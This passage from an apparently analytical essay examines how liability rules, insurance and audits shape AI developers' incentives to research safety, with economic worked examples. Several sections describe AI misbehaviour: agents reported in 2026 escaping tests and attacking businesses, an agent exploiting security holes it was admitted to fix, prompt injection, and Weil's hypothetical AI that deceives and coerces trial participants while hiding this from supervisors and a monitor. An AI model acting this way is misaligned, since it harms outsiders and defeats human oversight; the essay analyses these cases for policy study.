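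Japanese law already made nuclear operators strictly liable, with no upper limit. Under Shavell's theory, this should have led them to investigate the risks fully, but his model assumes that the injurer can pay. An operator has much less reason to investigate a possible disaster if the damages would far exceed its assets.

Kierans and colleagues argue that knowledge generally protects companies, because a developer that documents its risks and how it manages them reduces its exposure to liability and can get insurance more easily. Part of their evidence is research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers about nuclear security. That research shows what those professionals believe, but it doesn't count cases won.

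Whether safety research helps or hurts a company in court depends on the liability rule. In a negligence case, the company's best defense is a record showing that it found a problem and dealt with it, while the claimant's best evidence is a record showing that the company found a problem and sold the product anyway. If nobody knows how to fix the problem, a company can more easily end up with the second kind of record without intending to. A developer that tests a model for deception, finds some and cannot fix it must either hold back the model or release it with the problem on record.

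Strict liability removes much of this difficulty, because the company owes compensation whether or not it knew of the danger. But a company that knew can still face punitive damages in America, and the 2024 Directive lets European claimants obtain test results.

Knowledge gained after the sale causes a similar problem. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that product liability law gives manufacturers poor incentives to recall products as information about harm emerges. A manufacturer might hesitate because a recall, while preventing future injuries, also helps people already hurt identify whom to sue.

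Even under strict liability, insurance can also give firms a reason not to learn about their risks. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) extends Shavell's analysis to people who dislike risk and can buy insurance. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of an accident, which is equally likely to cost $2 million or $18 million. An insurer that knows no more than this charges a fair premium of $1 million. If the firm first finds out which kind of accident it faces, its premium will be $200,000 or $1.8 million. The average is still $1 million, but a firm that dislikes risk would rather pay that amount for certain, so it prefers not to find out.

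Information is still useful if it helps the firm choose better precautions. When no precaution works, the firm loses that benefit and is left with only the gamble. The information could still help it decide whether to sell at all, but Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model leaves out that choice.

One problem with Weil's proposal of compulsory insurance is that a developer might put off a dangerous-capability test until it had signed its policy. Insurers could prevent this by requiring the test first, and they can raise the premium at renewal after a bad year.

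### The price of a solution

The firm in the release example would earn $100 million from a system that might cause an $800 million accident. Suppose the firm can first spend $10 million on research that has a 20% chance of eliminating the danger.

| Chance of an accident | Under strict liability, without research | What success is worth to the firm | Expected value of the research | Expected value under a defense |
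|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The firm releases and expects to keep $20 million | $80 million | $16 million | $0 |
| 15% | The firm does not release | $100 million | $20 million | $0 |

At a 10% accident risk, successful research would save the firm $80 million in expected damages. A 20% chance of success is worth $16 million, so the firm should do the research. It would do so at any chance of success above 12.5%, which happens to equal the highest accident risk at which it would release the system. At a 15% risk, the firm would not release the system without successful research, so success is valuable because it lets the firm sell the system, not because it saves damages. A 10% chance of success is then enough to justify the cost.

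If a defense excuses unavoidable dangers, the firm releases the system anyway and keeps its $100 million. Research would reduce the expected harm to outsiders by $16 million at a 10% risk and by $24 million at 15%, but the firm would gain nothing from doing it.

Strict liability also leads the firm to reject research with poor prospects. At a 10% accident risk, it won't spend $10 million on research with a 5% chance of success, and on these figures it shouldn't, because the expected saving is only $4 million. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues more generally that, for almost all products, eliminating every risk makes no economic sense.

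The firm will never pay more for a cure than it can earn from the system, because it can always avoid liability by not releasing. So once the chance of an accident passes 12.5%, a higher chance doesn't lead the firm to spend more on research. A firm with a 90% chance of causing a disaster would spend no more on a cure than one with a 15% chance. If the firm can make the small release described earlier, which would earn it $18 million, a cure is worth only $82 million to it at a 15% risk.

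Delay can also make research unprofitable. Suppose the research takes a year, during which rivals take $10 million of the firm's earnings. At a 10% risk, the firm would lose that $10 million and spend another $10 million on research for an expected saving of $16 million, so it would release the product at once. At a 15% risk, liability would keep the product off the market anyway, so the firm would lose no earnings by waiting and the research would still be profitable. Liability therefore gives firms the most reliable incentive to fund research when it would otherwise keep their products off the market.

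The example leaves out every reason for research except liability. Customers dislike agents that delete their files, so developers would work on the problem even if nobody could sue. Liability adds an incentive mostly where agents harm outsiders, such as a company whose computers an agent breaks into, because outsiders aren't customers the developer could lose.

### A problem that may have no solution

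If a safety problem is unsolvable, no liability rule can produce a solution, however large the damages. Strict liability can still keep the system off the market, but a firm that knows there is no solution will not fund a search for one.

Firms don't know in advance whether a safety problem has a solution. Suppose a firm thinks the odds are even. If there is a solution, each $10 million research project has a 40% chance of finding it, so the first project has a 20% chance overall, as before.

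A failed project is evidence that the problem can't be solved. After one failure, the probability that it can be solved falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the next project has a 15% chance of success. At a 10% accident risk, that project is still worthwhile for the firm. After two failures, the chance of success is about 10.6%, below the 12.5% the firm needs, so it stops.

The firm gives up while there is still about a 26% probability that a solution exists. Outsiders can't tell from its decision whether the problem is impossible to solve or just too expensive for this firm. Higher stakes make the firm only a little more persistent. If the accident risk is 15%, it tries a third time and then stops.

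Learning that a problem has no solution is valuable because it saves the cost of looking for one. On these figures, the firm's research plan is worth $7.6 million to it at the outset. If the firm could first learn for certain whether a solution exists, it would spend nothing on an unsolvable problem and keep working on a solvable one until it succeeded. That would raise the plan's value to $27.5 million, so the firm should pay up to about $20 million for the answer, twice the cost of a research project.

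A firm with a defense for unavoidable dangers gains nothing from solving a safety problem or from learning whether it can be solved. This suggests that strict liability should increase demand for work like the impossibility theorems on alignment. But the existing theorems are too general to show whether the problem can be solved in a particular firm's system.

### When rivals can use the answer

Firms find it hard to keep research results to themselves. Suppose ten firms face the same 10% accident risk, and any solution that one finds will soon reach the others. A $10 million project with a 5% chance of success is worth $4 million to the firm that pays for it and $40 million to all ten together. No firm would fund it alone, even under strict liability. If they shared the cost, each would pay $1 million and expect to save $4 million.

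Firms that share the cost of research may be tempted not to find a safer design, because all of them benefit if each can plead that none exists. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major car manufacturers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it. Their alleged motive was similar, though they were trying to avoid regulation rather than damages.

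A firm could also keep its solution secret. Under strict liability it would save $80 million in expected damages that its rivals would still have to pay. This gives it a good reason to do the research but little reason to publish the solution, so nine dangerous systems would stay on sale. A patent works better because the firm can license the method.

Patents also give outsiders a reason to do research that manufacturers have no interest in doing. Around 2000 the inventor Stephen Gass offered table saw manufacturers a device that stops the blade almost instantly when it touches skin. They did not adopt it, and he set up his own company, SawStop, to sell saws with it. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who badly injured his hand on another company's saw, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict the next year.

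Before the invention, a manufacturer could say that no one knew how to build such a saw. Afterward, claimants could cite it as a reasonable alternative design. In the release example, a firm that has lost the defense this way would pay up to $80 million for a license at a 10% risk, the same as under strict liability. So under the American defense, the research is worth nothing to the manufacturer but may be worth a great deal to an outside inventor who can license it.

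This helps less with AI. Gass could buy a saw and experiment on it, but testing a method for aligning the most advanced models usually requires access to such a model, and often the computers to train one. The companies that have both are the ones that could raise the defense.

Lawsuits produce some of the missing knowledge. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) argues that the tort system generates socially valuable information about how to avoid accidents, and that it has the advantage of two opposing sides with equal stakes. Litigation made the asbestos executives' letters public. But parties often settle before a court decides the case, as they did in the Character.AI case, and the information may then stay private.

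### Learning from use

In Shavell's model, research happens in a laboratory, but Goeschl and Pfrommer argue that many dangers show up only when people use a product. They cite a study claiming that more than half of FDA-approved drugs turn out to have serious side effects that clinical trials missed. If they are right, strict liability may prevent the use that would reveal whether a product is safe.

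In a two-period model, nobody knows in the first period whether a technology is dangerous. If enough people use it then, everyone knows by the second period.

Suppose 40 farmers could plant a new seed, and their gains per season are evenly spread from nothing to $40,000. There is a 50% chance that the seed contaminates neighboring land, which would cost the neighbors $100,000 for each farm that plants it. A farmer can cut that cost to $40,000 by spending $30,000 on a barrier. If ten farmers plant the seed, one season will show whether it contaminates neighboring land.

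Under strict liability, no farmer plants the seed, because each would expect to pay $50,000 with or without the barrier, which is more than any of them would gain. As a result, nobody learns whether the seed is harmless.

Now suppose a farmer who builds the barrier owes nothing. Only the ten farmers with gains above $30,000 will plant. In the first season they gain $350,000 and spend $300,000 on barriers, while the neighbors suffer $200,000 of expected harm, for a net loss of $150,000. But the seed has an even chance of proving harmless, in which case all 40 farmers together gain $800,000 every later season. Counting just one later season, the trial is worth an expected $250,000.

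The argument supports only some negligence rules. In Goeschl and Pfrommer's model, the regulator sets the standard of care partly to limit how many people take part, and returns to strict liability once the facts are known. Strict liability can also produce the information if the stakes are large enough and some farmers would gain enough to plant the seed even after paying for the expected harm.

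The neighbors bear the losses from this experiment. A government could instead keep strict liability and subsidize ten farmers to plant, which would produce the same knowledge and compensate anyone harmed. That would cost public money, and someone would have to decide which experiments to fund.

The model also depends on harm that appears quickly, stays limited and can be traced to the seed. An agent that deletes folders meets these conditions, and a company can release it to 1,000 users and watch, but a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do something irreversible does not meet them. The farmers also learn only whether the seed is dangerous. If people already know that an AI model sometimes deceives its users, releasing it will show how often it does so, but not necessarily how to stop it.

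### What happened when liability changed

Economists have a few measurements of how liability affects research in general, though not safety research in particular.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers using insurance data on liability costs in their industries. At the average level of liability costs in the sample, liability increased research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The effect was positive where liability costs were low or moderate and negative where they were very high. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as expected if companies were responding to claims about defective designs.

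This pattern fits Spradley's hopes and the history of childhood vaccines. But a comparison between industries can mislead, because developing many new products may itself attract more lawsuits. The figures also don't show how much of the extra research was about safety.

A better test is to look at what happens when the law changes. Galasso and Luo did this in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), and found that medical device patents fell after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The effect came mainly from inventors in those states and was strongest in the fields where patients sue most often. The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, which gives inventors more reason to develop it.

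Their study of implants found that the fear of liability reduced patenting, but the two findings are compatible. A surgeon can reduce the risk of being sued by using a better device. DuPont could not reduce its legal bills by improving a polymer that was not at fault, so it stopped selling to implant makers. Liability seems to encourage research when the people who pay the legal bills can use what they learn to lower them.

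In the malpractice study, limits on liability did not seem to affect the number of top-quality patents. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that liability will solve alignment, because liability may lead companies to make many modest improvements without changing how often anyone makes a breakthrough.

In 2004 the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, reported to the European Commission on the economic effects of Europe's development-risk clause. The institute concluded that the clause protects the incentive to innovate, partly because companies don't have to divert money from research to insurance. It also concluded that high-technology firms would find it very hard to get insurance without the clause.

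This is weaker evidence than the American studies because it doesn't measure what happened to research when a country adopted or abandoned the defense. Finland and Luxembourg offered an obvious, if imperfect, comparison. The conclusion about insurance also looks too pessimistic given what the Finnish working group later reported. A clause that protects research into new products may still discourage research into their hidden dangers.

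### Software security

Software companies have sold insecure products for decades and have rarely had to pay for the consequences. Their license terms disclaim liability, American tort law seldom compensates purely financial losses, and Europe's 1985 Directive did not mention software. This makes software security the closest precedent for AI, but it is hard to interpret. Software may still be insecure because companies had little reason to fix it, or because secure software is extremely difficult to write.

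In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory. Programming languages that prevent most such errors had existed for years, but the industry was slow to adopt them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the security flaws in Android to 24% in five years, as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages. Google made this change without any liability forcing it to.

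Stronger guarantees are much more expensive. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, did exactly what its specification required. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the project took about 20 person-years. Ordinary commercial programs run to millions of lines.

The 2024 Directive will allow a partial test, because it extends strict liability to software but excludes business losses. Companies that sell similar programs to households and businesses will therefore face new liability mainly for the household versions. Researchers could compare the household and business versions before and after December 2026, as Galasso and Luo compared implants with other devices.

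If household software became more secure than business software, weak incentives were at least partly to blame for its earlier insecurity. If companies spent much more on securing it and successful attacks continued at the same rate, the difficulty of securing software would be the better explanation. If neither spending nor security changed, that would be weak evidence about difficulty, because the claims might have been too small for companies to notice. Comparing Finland with its neighbors would not work, since companies sell the same program everywhere.

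The period for this test is short because the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for both household and business products, begin in December 2027. After that, researchers will find it hard to separate the effects of liability from those of regulation.

The same comparison would be more informative for AI agents if researchers separated two kinds of failure. Some failures, such as deleting files without asking, have a known remedy. Others have no complete remedy. One of these is *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. If liability reduced only the first kind, companies had been neglecting precautions they already knew about. If it also reduced the second, someone had found a new method, and too little spending was part of the reason nobody had found it earlier. If spending on the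 second kind rose for years and the failures continued, that would be evidence that the problem is hard, but not that it is unsolvable.

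## Who bears the loss, and losses nobody can pay

Even if liability neither keeps a dangerous product off the market nor leads to a fix, it still determines who pays for the injuries. Moving a loss from the injured person to the seller costs money and doesn't make the loss smaller. The move is worthwhile if the seller can bear the loss more easily than the injured person can, but a seller with no money can't bear it.

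### When moving a loss is worthwhile

Suppose a company sells 10,000 heaters a year, and one of them has a fault nobody can detect and burns down a $500,000 house. Without liability, the family that owns the house is ruined. If the company is liable, it adds $50 to the price of every heater to cover the loss. The total loss is the same, but most buyers will hardly notice the $50.

Now suppose the fault costs every buyer $50 instead. The total is still $500,000, but making the company bear it achieves nothing, because the buyers would pay it back through a higher price.

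Lawsuits are also an expensive way to move money. Roughly half of what American tort cases cost defendants reaches the victims, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. At that rate, the company has to spend $1 million for the family to receive $500,000, and the price of a heater rises by $100. That may still be worth paying for protection against ruin. But if the fault costs every buyer $50, each pays $100 more for a heater to get $50 back. Ball puts the share that reaches victims in the federal vaccine program at 85%, and at that rate the price of a heater would rise by only $59.

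If the family has home insurance, other policyholders already share the loss. Liability then moves it from the home insurer to the heater company's insurer, and both may pay lawyers to dispute the claim. Spreading losses through liability therefore helps most where people have no insurance of their own, as is often the case with lost earnings.

Spreading losses through prices can also be unfair. George Priest argued in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987) that poorer buyers end up subsidizing richer ones. A surgeon and a cleaner pay the same extra $100 for a heater, but if the heater injures them, the surgeon can claim far more in lost earnings.

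### Risks with no history

Insurers normally base their prices on past claims. According to *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, insurers decide what a policy should cover as claims arrive over the years, and AI hasn't been in wide use long enough for that.

Without past claims, the insurer has to guess the risk, and its customers may know more than it does. Suppose it believes that a seller of AI agents has between a 1% and a 5% chance of facing a $10 million claim, and charges everyone $300,000. A seller who knows that its own chance is 1% would pay three times the fair price, so it doesn't buy. The sellers who do buy are the riskier ones, so the insurer has to raise its price.

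Insurance also works best when claims are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim. An insurer that charges each company $10,000 collects $10 million, enough for the ten claims it expects. With another $10 million in reserve, it could pay 20 claims, and it would run short less than once in 500 years. But if all the companies use the same AI model, and the claims come from a fault in that model, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once. The average cost is the same, but the insurer now needs $1 billion to cover the worst case.

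Insurers in the United States give this as a main reason for their caution. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a failure in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims at once. This difference may also explain why Finnish insurers have been able to cover undiscoverable defects in ordinary products, since a bad heater design harms only one maker's customers.

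### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so a policy that covered injuries or defamation might also cover them when a chatbot caused them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how insurers began to withdraw it.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. Berkley's wording would have excluded claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

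In January 2026 new standard exclusions for generative AI took effect. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the policy wording that most American business insurers use. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
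- A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products.

Insurers can choose whether to use AI exclusions. By May, state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers for these exclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A lawyer who spoke to Jergler in August thought the filings would probably be followed by wider use. But nobody seems to have counted how many policies actually contain the exclusions.

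Insurers also began to revise their cyber policies after AI agents from several companies broke out of tests and attacked other businesses. Insurers usually write these policies with an intruder in mind. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security holes. If the agent exploits one of the holes and exposes customers' data, the company suffers a loss even though there was no attacker and the agent's initial access was authorized.

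Other insurers, such as Munich Re and several start-ups, sell separate AI policies with limits of between $2 million and $50 million. Insurers also removed cyberattacks from ordinary policies before selling separate cover for them, and that market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. The AI exclusions may likewise be a stage in building a market. But even in the mature cyber market, insurers avoid the largest correlated losses. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging attacks by foreign states.

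The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, while developers cannot find large enough policies. Dey (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic was using some of its own funds toward legal settlements. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (October 2026), the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in describing a shortage because he sells such insurance, but Aon's Kalinich also said that the industry lacked capacity for developers.

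### Firms that cannot pay

A *judgment-proof* firm cannot pay the full damages a court could order. Shavell analyzed such firms in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof firm ignores the harm it can't pay for, so it takes too little care and engages in too much dangerous activity.

In the release example, the firm would earn $100 million from a system that might cause an $800 million accident, and research costing $10 million has a 20% chance of removing the danger. Now suppose the firm has only $300 million, including what it earns from the release.

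| Chance of an accident | Expected bill if the firm can pay in full | Expected bill if it has $300 million | Value of the research if it can pay in full | Value of the research if it has $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | $30 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| 15% | $120 million | $45 million | $20 million | $9 million |

At a 15% risk, a firm that could pay in full would keep the system off the market. The firm with $300 million releases it and expects to gain $55 million. It would release the system at any risk below one in three. At both levels of risk, the research is now worth less to the firm than it costs, so the firm doesn't do it. If the accident happens, the victims recover 37.5 cents of every dollar they lost.

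The firm would also no longer prefer the small release to a tenth of the customers, because it would come out $25.5 million ahead, less than half of what it expects from the full release.

The firm also has no reason to make a disaster smaller. If it spent $1 million to halve the damage from the accident, it would owe $400 million but still pay only $300 million, so the spending would save it nothing. It would pay the same $300 million if the accident did $800 billion in damage.

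The firm also will not buy full insurance voluntarily. At a 15% risk, a fair premium for an $800 million policy is $120 million, and most of that would cover harm the firm would otherwise never have paid for.

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by putting a dangerous business into a small subsidiary, because its owners normally risk only what they invested. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

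Claimants respond by looking for a richer defendant. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured someone in America, the easiest company to sue would be Anthropic, however little it had contributed to the harm. Ball regards this as a flaw in tort law. But it does get the victim paid, and if the fault lay in the model, the developer should pay.

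### Johns-Manville and the asbestos trusts

Johns-Manville, the lead defendant in *Beshada*, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, about seven weeks after the New Jersey judges struck out its defense. It was still large and profitable, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more.

The bankruptcy court approved a plan under which a trust took over the asbestos claims and the company went on making building materials. The trust, which opened in 1988, received most of the company's stock and a share of its profits. It soon had far more claims than its planners had expected and nearly ran out of cash. In 1995 it began paying 10% of each claim's value, and in 2001 it cut that to 5%. A sick worker whose claim the trust valued at $200,000 then received $10,000.

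Dozens of other companies followed Johns-Manville into bankruptcy and set up their own trusts. Lloyd Dixon and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, found in *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010) that the median trust paid 25% of a claim's value. Meanwhile, lawyers sued companies with weaker links to asbestos, and an earlier RAND report counted more than 8,000 defendants. It also found that claimants had received only about 42% of the roughly $70 billion that asbestos litigation had cost by 2002.

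The trusts shared out the remaining money, including some for people who had not yet fallen ill. Without them, the first claimants might have taken everything. But the bankruptcy came too late to influence the people who sold the asbestos. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, and by 1982 the company had long ago paid out its 1940s profits as salaries and dividends. A court cannot check at the time of a sale whether the company will be able to pay when the claims arrive.

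### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants because nobody could insure them against the worst accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance available, then $60 million, added $500 million of government cover, and limited their liability to the total.

Congress later replaced most of the government's part with a pool. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Above that, the Act only commits Congress to consider what else to do.

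The limit seems to have affected deployment. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted a finding that the company would probably not have completed its new reactors without the Act, and held the limit constitutional. In terms of the release example, the government moved the firm from the row where it stays off the market to the row where it sells.

Kierans and colleagues note that a cap helps to compensate victims quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. The American system has never faced a disaster on the largest scale. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in 1979. The Fukushima disaster has cost more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, at least four times the American pool. The operator's liability was unlimited under Japanese law, but it could not pay, so the state provided the funds and took control of the company.

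Suppose the release example had a similar limit, with the firm liable for $300 million and the government paying the rest. The victims would receive the whole $800 million. But at a 15% risk the firm would still expect to pay only $45 million, so it would release the system, and taxpayers would expect to pay $75 million. A public guarantee compensates the victims, but to make the release less attractive as well, the government would have to charge the firm $75 million for the guarantee.

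The pool is the more promising part of the Act. Each operator helps pay for accidents at its rivals' plants, so it has a reason to care how those rivals operate. A similar pool would give AI developers an incentive that ordinary liability doesn't provide. A firm that found a way to prevent a dangerous failure would gain by sharing it with its rivals, because it would otherwise help pay for their accidents.

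The Price-Anderson Act is a precedent for the government guarantee that insurers and brokers are now calling for on AI. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that governments often have to act as insurer of last resort for rare catastrophes that private insurance can't fully cover. But she doubts that public money should insure a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

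### Losses beyond any court

Some losses are too large for any pool, and a few would leave nobody to compensate.

American law already undervalues deaths. In most states the family claims mainly for what it has lost, such as the dead person's earnings, and the loss of life itself counts for little or nothing. A retired widower without dependants may leave almost no claim, although the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. A disaster that killed whole families would leave fewer people able to sue, and one that killed everyone would leave no claimants or courts.

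A company's owners would also die in such a disaster, which gives them a reason to be careful even without liability. But they would bear only a tiny part of the loss, and liability would not increase their share. Any legal incentive has to come from something that happens before the disaster.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes to make companies pay for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

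Compensation comes to $10 million. But the accident also shows that the company released a system that deceives people, and that a similar system might have waited for an opportunity to do something far worse. Suppose the jury finds that the release carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant. Weil would add that amount as punitive damages, which are sums above compensation that courts normally use to punish.

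The $2 billion is the right sum only if the company was certain to have such an accident. If the chance was 10%, a company planning its release would expect to pay only $200 million. For the company to take the whole risk into account, the award would have to be $20 billion. In general the award should be *qH/w*, where *q* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, and *w* is the chance of a smaller accident that leads to an award. If the company expected four such accidents, each award should be $500 million.

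The rarer warning accidents are, the larger each award has to be, and the more likely the company is to be judgment-proof again. A company with $5 billion can bear the full $2 billion risk only if a warning accident is at least 40% likely. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such accidents are unlikely.

A company can also prevent warning accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In the case with a 10% chance of a warning accident, suppose a $10 million filter would stop the system from recruiting patients dishonestly, while $500 million of research would make it honest in general. Either would save the company $2 billion in expected punitive damages, so it buys the cheaper filter. The filter leaves the 0.2% chance of a catastrophe in place and prevents the smaller accident that might have revealed it.

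Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little about the large risk, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. He would base punitive damages partly on how closely the two are linked. That would help a court decide which accidents warrant punitive damages, but the company with the filter has no accident, so its case never reaches court. The objection is strongest for a system that conceals its aims, because a company that trains away every visible sign of deception can't easily tell whether the deception itself is gone.

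Some warning incidents injure nobody, so there is no lawsuit in which a court could award damages. The companies whose agents broke out of tests in 2026 reported no damage, according to Reuters.

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove against an AI developer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil points out that some precedents support higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but only the Supreme Court could relax the constitutional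 limit. Most countries in continental Europe do not award punitive damages at all.

Each participant in the trial would also receive 200 times his loss. Weil suggests that legislation could divert part of the money into a fund for AI safety.

The 0.2% estimate may be the hardest part to get right. If the jury found 0.02% instead, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which figure is right. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to someone who wants a regulator to set detailed rules, but it is less convincing to a company that may have to pay the extra $1.8 billion.

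### Compulsory insurance

Weil's proposal to make insurance compulsory addresses judgment-proof firms more directly. If the firm in the release example must carry $800 million of cover, a fair premium is $80 million at a 10% risk and $120 million at 15%. The firm then releases the system at 10% but not at 15%, which is what it would do if it could pay the damages itself.

But nobody sells such a policy to an AI developer. If Munich Re's limit is $50 million, a rule requiring $800 million of insurance would keep a system off the market even if it had only a 1% chance of causing an $800 million accident, an expected harm of $8 million. Weil would let companies use investors' capital instead of a policy, which would help the largest ones. If the legislature required only what insurers sell, the developer would still be judgment-proof for everything above $50 million.

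Weil's two proposals are also hard to combine in California and New York, which ban insurance against punitive damages because they hold that a wrongdoer should feel the punishment. Under his plan, punitive damages are the price of a risk, so the ban makes less sense, but a legislature would have to change it before an insurer could include that price in a premium.

In an article that prompted Weil's, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mainly be a "gap-filler" until the government regulates advanced AI. According to Weil, they doubt tort law can deal with very large harms, worry that it develops too slowly, and suggest Price-Anderson as a possible model. Weil replies that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas no set of rules short of a ban would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers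 to bear the risk of catastrophe, and thinks Price-Anderson makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation.

His point about missing rules is a good argument against detailed safety standards, but regulators can also refuse permission. A refusal works before the accident and does not depend on how much money the company has. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell's main reasons for preferring regulation were that a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes and may escape a lawsuit, and both apply to a catastrophe.

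### Liability limits in return for audits

Several proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits if they let outsiders check their work. Ball proposes that the government license private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that opted in would not be liable in tort when customers misused its models, unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. If the government withdrew an organization's license for lax auditing, every developer it had certified would lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless auditors.

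Ball compares AI with the telephone network. Nobody sues the phone company when a swindler makes a call, and he thinks that making developers pay for everything people do with AI would be like making them pay for the misdeeds of civilization. He also worries that a single bad verdict could set the American industry back. The telephone comparison is imperfect because, unlike a phone company, an AI developer may supply the swindler's script, and can often see what a customer is asking for and refuse.

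Ball's proposal would not change liability for most alignment failures. The woman who told her agent not to touch her photographs did not misuse it, so she could still sue. It would also keep developers liable when a model escapes during their own tests and harms strangers.

| Proposal or law | What the developer does | What it gets | What an injured person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Passes yearly audits by a licensed private organization | No tort liability for customers' misuse | Most claims against the developer over misuse |
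| Kierans and colleagues | Obtains federal certification of its safety practices | A limit on damages, as in Price-Anderson | Anything above the limit |
| California's SB 813 | Chooses an audit by a state-approved organization | Evidence it can use in court | Nothing automatically |

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defense to claims for injury and property damage. Under the less generous version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports. Mondaq finds the phrase's exact meaning unclear but expects courts to treat an audit as a point in the company's favor.

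That may depend on what the auditor found, since an audit, like a company's own safety records, can help either side in a negligence case.

Liability limits are easiest to justify when auditors know what a safe product looks like. If nobody knows, an audit can show only that the developer followed the best available practice, and limiting liability on that basis in effect restores the state-of-the-art defense. Vaccine makers still had to satisfy the FDA, but none of the three arrangements in the table clearly gives an auditor the power to keep an AI model off the market.
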